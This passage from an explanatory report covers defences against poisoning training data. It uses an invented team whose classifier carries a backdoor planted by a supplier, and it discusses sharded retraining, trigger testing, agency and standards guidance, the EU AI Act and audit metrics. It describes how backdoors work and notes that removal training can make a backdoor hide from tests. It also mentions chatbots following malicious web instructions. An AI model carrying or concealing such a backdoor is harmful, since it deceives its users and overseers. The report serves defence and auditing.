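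If the classifier is too important to switch off, the hypothetical team could reasonably use unlearning as a temporary measure while it retrains the model. Unlearning would be hard to justify as the only repair if the team can afford to retrain.

### Sharded training

A team can also set up training so that later retraining takes less computation. Bourtoule and colleagues published one such method in 2021, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. Like Deep Partition Aggregation, it splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, usually by voting. To remove a record, the team retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

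With 20 shards, each of the invented team's models trains on 100,000 records. If the team assigns records to shards at random, the expected share of shards that contain at least one of the 250 poisoned records is

1 − (19/20)²⁵⁰ ≈ 99.9997%.

The team would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models, so sharding would save nothing. If it keeps each supplier's records together, with two suppliers in each shard, all the poison is in one shard and the team has to repeat only 5% of the training, or 2.5% if it drops all of Supplier 17's records. Poison from three suppliers could affect up to three shards, or 15% of the training.

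Slicing can reduce retraining further. The team trains each model on one slice of its shard at a time and saves a copy after each slice. If it trained on the other supplier's records first, it can return to the copy it saved before training on Supplier 17's records and repeat no training.

Keeping each supplier's data together also helps with tracing. The team can run the suspicious message through each of the 20 models. If only one sorts it as an enquiry, the list of suspects shrinks from 40 suppliers to two. The team should log each model's vote, because the other 19 models would normally outvote the poisoned one and nobody would notice the backdoor.

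Sharding lowers accuracy because each model learns from less data. In tests of Deep Partition Aggregation, accuracy stayed high on handwritten digits but fell sharply on photographs as the number of models rose. The team should therefore compare 20 small models with one large one before deciding whether to shard. A developer of large language models would probably lose too much accuracy, since each model would train on only a twentieth of the text.

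If the team loses both the list of which records went into which shard and the supplier numbers needed to rebuild it, it has to retrain everything, even though the data was sharded. If it has overwritten the saved copies of the model, it also can't use the slices to shorten retraining.

### Testing the replacement

The team should test the replacement model first on the message that exposed the problem, then on many new messages containing the same product code. If the trigger fails in 300 out of 300 independent tests, it could still work up to about 1% of the time (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The team should run the old model on the same messages for comparison. If the trigger rarely works on the old model either, the test is too weak to show that the replacement is an improvement.

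After a repair that adjusts the old model, testing only the exact trigger can be misleading. A review by Reese and colleagues describes a study in which training intended to remove a backdoor sometimes taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. The backdoor then appeared less often in tests but was still there. The team should therefore test shortened, misspelt and rearranged versions of the product code as well as the original.

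## Requirements, audits and adoption

Government agencies and standards bodies now recommend many of the practices described so far, but most of their guidance is voluntary. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which already imposes some training-data duties on developers of general-purpose models. Its stricter data requirements for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

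### The May 2025 joint guidance

The joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and US, British and New Zealand agencies published in May 2025 deals most directly with training data. It lists ten practices, which the table groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Practices | What the agencies cite |
|---|---|---|
| Trace data and detect changes | Use reliable sources and track provenance; check hashes; sign the original data and every revision | Official standards and guidelines, and one broad research survey |
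| Keep intruders out and data secret | Use trusted infrastructure; classify data and control access; encrypt it; use certified storage; erase drives before reuse | US government standards and guidance |
| Limit what a leak reveals | Mask personal details, add statistical noise, or train without pooling the data | A NIST report and two research papers |
| Keep protection up to date | Repeat risk assessments | NIST's risk frameworks |

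None of the ten is backed by an experiment showing that it prevents poisoning. But mathematics supports the use of hashes, and long experience with other software supports access control, so the lack of experiments is a less serious problem than it seems.

The agencies rely more on experiments later in the document, in their advice on web data. They draw on Carlini and colleagues for the two attacks on web datasets and the defences against them, including hash checks and changes to snapshot timing. They write that this work "demonstrated" that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. "Demonstrated" is too strong, because the figure is an estimate that the researchers themselves doubted anyone could reach.

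The advice on poisoned records has less support. The agencies recommend anomaly detection, data sanitisation and voting among several models, but cite no tests of these methods. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them, citing a web page from the security organisation OWASP. The experiments by Souly and colleagues, published five months later, suggest that a team should not rely on added clean data to stop a backdoor.

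The agencies admit that it is "currently impractical to prescribe precise methods" for filtering web-scale data, and call it a best-effort endeavour. This is consistent with the mixed results of filters in tests.

It fits less well with their advice on certification. They urge buyers to consider requiring a formal statement from dataset and model providers that their systems are free from known compromised data. Supplier 17 could sign such a statement even if its data contained the 250 planted records. If it planted them itself, it would lie, and if one of its call centres planted them, it could sign honestly because it knew of no problem. Limiting the statement to known compromises also gives providers a reason not to screen their data.

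The agencies also want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. Nobody could establish this for a dataset of 2,000,000 records. If a curator read 24,000 of them at random, could recognise any poisoned record and found none, they could conclude only that the whole dataset probably contained fewer than about 250 poisoned records.

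A signed statement is still useful in a contract because it makes the supplier liable if the statement is false. It would be more informative if it listed the dataset version, the tests the supplier ran and the results. The agencies suggest something similar elsewhere, when they ask providers for evidence that their filtering works.

The guidance is not binding. In its press release, the US signals intelligence agency, the NSA, says organisations "are encouraged to adopt" the practices (NSA, 2025). It names defence contractors and operators of national security systems among the main intended readers.

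### The 2026 supply-chain guidance

In March 2026, the NSA and six other agencies endorsed a second document, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the original version in October 2025. The document covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data.

The main advice on data that the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) adds is to quarantine and test it before using it internally. A team would keep each delivery of outside data on an isolated system, scan it automatically for malicious content and poisoning, and move it only after it passes. This should work well against files that attack the software opening them, but it stops poisoned data only if the scan can detect the poisoning.

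The agencies also tell organisations to require a bill of materials for AI systems and to keep it up to date. They warn that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes someone made before publication. They add that a comparison with reference data is worthless if the reference data is also poisoned. Baracaldo and colleagues found the same problem when they cleaned only half of their data.

This guidance is also voluntary and lets each organisation decide which measures come first. But it recommends putting security requirements and audit rights into contracts with suppliers, through which a customer can make the advice binding on them.

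### NIST's taxonomy and control overlays

One of NIST's two relevant projects is a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, including poisoning. The current final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025), which NIST describes as voluntary guidance. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor that concentrates on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

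The other project would give organisations more direct instructions. NIST already publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls for all kinds of computer systems. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adapted to a particular use. NIST's page for the project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), lists five planned uses. The page's title changed in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

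The invented team's classifier would come under the overlay for predictive AI. In a January 2026 outline of that overlay, NIST (2026) applies least privilege to programs as well as people, and asks organisations to consider giving each training pipeline its own identity, with access only to specific datasets. The outline has organisations record data and pipeline settings as part of their approved configuration, and scan for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals they choose. NIST lists provenance among the further controls it may include.

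NIST planned to publish a full draft by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. In October 2026, the project page still had only the outline and an earlier concept paper. The finished overlays will be optional, according to NIST. The outline assumes that an organisation has already put in place NIST's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance, which would be a lot of work for a small team.

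### The European baseline standard

The European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so readers can easily see which practices an organisation could skip and still claim to comply.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Assets and versions | Keep an inventory, including how assets depend on each other; manage versions | – |
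| Public training data | Document how developers obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it | Record at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection |
| Screening | Check and sanitise data; repeat this when revising a model after user feedback | – |
| Recovery | Write, test and maintain a recovery plan | Make sure that someone can restore a known good state |
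| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for signs of drift or poisoning |

Some of the recommendations matter more than the requirements beside them. ETSI explains that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and that a source's address and collection time let them check whether a reported attack is in their data. A developer who records only "public web pages, collected in 2026" might meet the requirement but couldn't make that check. Similarly, a recovery plan is of little use without a good version to restore. ETSI also requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share, but that rule does not mention datasets.

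European standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text as a national standard. The deadline requires these bodies to publish the standard but does not require companies to follow it. EVS, the Estonian body, lists no directive or regulation behind the standard in its entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). As with the supply-chain guidance, a customer could still make compliance a condition of a contract. ETSI also recommends that developers check that their outside providers follow the standard.

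### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is law, but its strictest data requirements cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage their training, validation and test data properly, including where the data came from and how it was collected, labelled and cleaned. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

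Neither article prescribes a filter, a hash function or an acceptable number of poisoned records. The invented team's classifier, which sorts customer messages, would probably not count as high-risk. If the team adapted it to rank job applicants, both articles would apply.

The requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed that date when it entered into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. One aim was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements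 apply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. That is a fair reason, since "as far as possible" and "where appropriate" give a developer little idea of how much work is enough.

Article 53 sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers must publish a summary of their training data. Unless an exemption for open models applies, they must also document where the data came from and how they prepared it.

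### Five measures for an auditor

A team will probably say "yes" if an auditor asks whether it tracks provenance or controls access. Numbers are harder to exaggerate, provided the auditor defines in advance what each one counts. ETSI's standard and NIST's outline set no targets for the five measures below, and the sample values are invented.

| Measure | Counted over | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
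| Records with a verified source | All records in the training set | 1,950,000 of 2,000,000 (97.5%) |
| Training runs pinned to a dataset version | All runs in the last quarter | 188 of 200 (94%) |
| Identities able to write to approved data | All people, programs and keys with any access | 6 of 85 |
| Days from an available fix to its installation | Every flaw on every machine, including fixes not yet installed | Median 6 days; 3 of 40 still open |
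| Hours to restore and verify a clean version | All drills in the last year | 5 hours on average in three drills; a fourth failed |

**Verified sources.** Supplier 17 is a real company that signed its delivery, so its records count as verified. The 50,000 unverified records may still be good. The team could also raise the verified share to 100% by leaving the unverified supplier out of the total, or by counting every record whose source field is filled in. The auditor should therefore draw records at random and trace each one to a signed delivery. If all 100 records in a sample of 100 trace back, the true share is probably above 97%.

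The 12 unpinned runs might be quick experiments, or one of them might have produced the model that customers use. Adding 800 short automated test runs, all pinned, would raise the share of pinned runs to 98.8% but leave the same 12 unpinned. Runs that produce released models therefore need a separate count. Even that count would not reveal poisoned data, because every run could be pinned to version 3, which contains the poison.

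The number of identities with write access can be low even when 20 people share one login, or when access is also possible through a link like Microsoft's storage token, which administrators had no way to list. The number can also rise when security improves. Suppose one of the six identities is an account that five data-cleaning jobs share, with permission to write everywhere. Giving each job its own narrow account would raise the total to ten, but a thief who stole one could do much less damage.

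The median and mean time to fix can hide a long delay on the most exposed machine. If 39 machines get an update after two days and the one that opens strangers' files gets it after 60, the median is two days and the mean is about three and a half. Counting only installed fixes lowers the figures further, because it leaves out the worst delays, which have not ended yet. Time to fix also omits problems that have no patch, such as the HDF5 feature that exposed Hugging Face's files.

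Time to restore measures how quickly a team can return to a clean version of a dataset. A team can restore an earlier version in minutes and confirm its signature, but that version may still contain a supplier's bad records. "Clean" should therefore mean that the version has passed the latest screening, not just that its hash matches. The auditor should also check whether a separate administrator controls the backup, since an intruder with the main login might otherwise delete both copies. The measured time usually excludes retraining, which may take far longer than restoring the data.

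The team could score perfectly on all five and still have the 250 poisoned records. An auditor can test screening more directly by arranging for a supplier to include 100 harmless marked records in a test delivery, then counting how many the team finds before training. If the team finds only 20, it would probably miss most real poison of the same kind. The result is much weaker evidence of how well the team would find poison designed differently. The team has to remove the test records afterwards.

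Audits also go out of date. An audit of training set version 3 gives little information about version 4, which may have new suppliers and new scripts. ETSI (2026), announcing a specification for automated, continuous checks, argues that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for systems that developers keep retraining. Automation would keep the five numbers current, but it would also repeat any mistake in how the team counts them, so somebody should still check a sample by hand.

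### What surveys of poisoning can show

The supply-chain guidance mentions 2025 research that found several organisations had been victims of data poisoning, and a survey that found most organisations had been affected by AI-related data leaks. For both, it omits the number of organisations affected, the sample, the wording of the question and the sponsor. Neither finding can support an estimate of how common poisoning is.

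The guidance also says that joint reporting has confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data. The statement links to the agencies' own May 2025 guidance, which describes how poisoning works and what harm it might do but names no incident. Attackers may well be poisoning training data, but the cited document doesn't provide evidence that they are.

Even a well-documented survey would have trouble measuring poisoning, because respondents can report only what they have noticed. Imagine two surveys of 1,000 organisations.

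| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with poisoned data | 10 (1%) | 500 (50%) |
| Of these, number that noticed and reported it | 5 | 55 |
| Other organisations that reported poisoning by mistake | 50 | 0 |
| Reported rate | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Both surveys would produce the same headline, although poisoning is 50 times as common in the second. Mistaken reports are likely because a bad label, data drift and an attack can all look alike. The supply-chain guidance describes a compromised AI library that installed cryptocurrency-mining software on users' computers in 2024. Investigators can identify such software, whereas a poisoned record may look like any other.

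Respondents may also understand the question differently. ETSI defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data into training datasets. The supply-chain guidance uses the term more loosely, to include cases in which a model treats part of the data as an instruction. A company whose chatbot followed malicious instructions on a web page might therefore answer "yes" even if nobody had tampered with its training data. A sponsor that sells security products has a reason to prefer the broader question. Companies that have had an incident may be more willing than others to take part, or their lawyers may forbid them to answer.

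Surveys of good practice have a similar weakness, because a manager may report the company's policy instead of what its engineers do. Direct counts are more reliable. The earlier counts, for example, show that open-source projects rarely pin their downloads and that few dataset cards describe where the data came from. But these counts cover public projects, and private companies may do better or worse. A more useful survey would ask companies for figures like those in the audit table, and ask anyone reporting an attack how they ruled out an ordinary mistake.
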